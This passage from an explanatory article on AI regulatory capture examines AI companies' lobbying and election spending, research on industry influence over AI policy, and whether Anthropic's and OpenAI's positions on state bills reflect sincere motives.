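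Campaigners for verification can also gain influence and funding. Fathom promotes state-approved verifiers, and AVERI, a non-profit, promotes independent audits of AI. AVERI's Nat Purser criticised Anthropic's draft for creating a federal system that could not evolve. She may well be right, and AVERI would also have more influence under a system that kept developing its standards.

### What AI companies spend, and what research has found

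OpenAI and Anthropic each spent less than $300,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and roughly $3 million in 2025, the latest full year. Meta spent more than $26 million in 2025. These disclosed totals cover lobbying on every subject, so they do not show how much was spent on liability. They also exclude lobbying in the states, where most AI laws have passed.

They also leave out election spending, which is far larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Amodei describes such funding as a defence against Leading the Future, according to 凤凰网. A start-up with twelve employees cannot match this spending, although investors such as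 Andreessen Horowitz lobby in the name of start-ups.

The most direct research on capture in AI is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), for which Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting as a means of influence, 13 mentioned advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. Because the interviews record experts' beliefs, they cannot establish how often companies succeed. Still, the experts' main worry is much closer to SB 3444 than to Sacks's accusation.

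Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies' own safety evaluations can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines how public comments bring evidence to regulators. Yackee and Yackee (2006) found that American agencies regulating other industries tended to change their rules to suit businesses that commented, but not other groups. If AI is similar, a start-up that cannot spare anyone to write comments will have less say over the details of the rules, even when no company is trying to exclude it.

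### Whether motives can be proved

Letters, endorsements and leaked drafts show what a company asked for but seldom why, because a company that feared AI catastrophes and one that wanted to burden its rivals could both have supported SB 53. Positions that cost a company money are more informative. Anthropic turned down legal protection when it opposed SB 3444, but experts had told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic was giving up little. Its support for reviews every 120 days in Massachusetts is better evidence of sincerity, since the reviews would cost Anthropic money too, though this evidence is weaker if it was already planning to commission them.

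OpenAI's support for the audits in Illinois can be read in the same two ways. The company accepted a real burden, but it also gained a milder model to cite against Massachusetts's stricter approach.

Most lobbying happens in private. Amodei writes that he did a great deal of similar work privately behind each of his published articles, and that Anthropic has always argued for the same things in private as in public. The leaked draft is a rare chance to check that claim. He concedes that its override of state laws went further than Anthropic's public position. One badly drafted clause does not show a secret strategy, but it became public only because somebody gave the text to a reporter.
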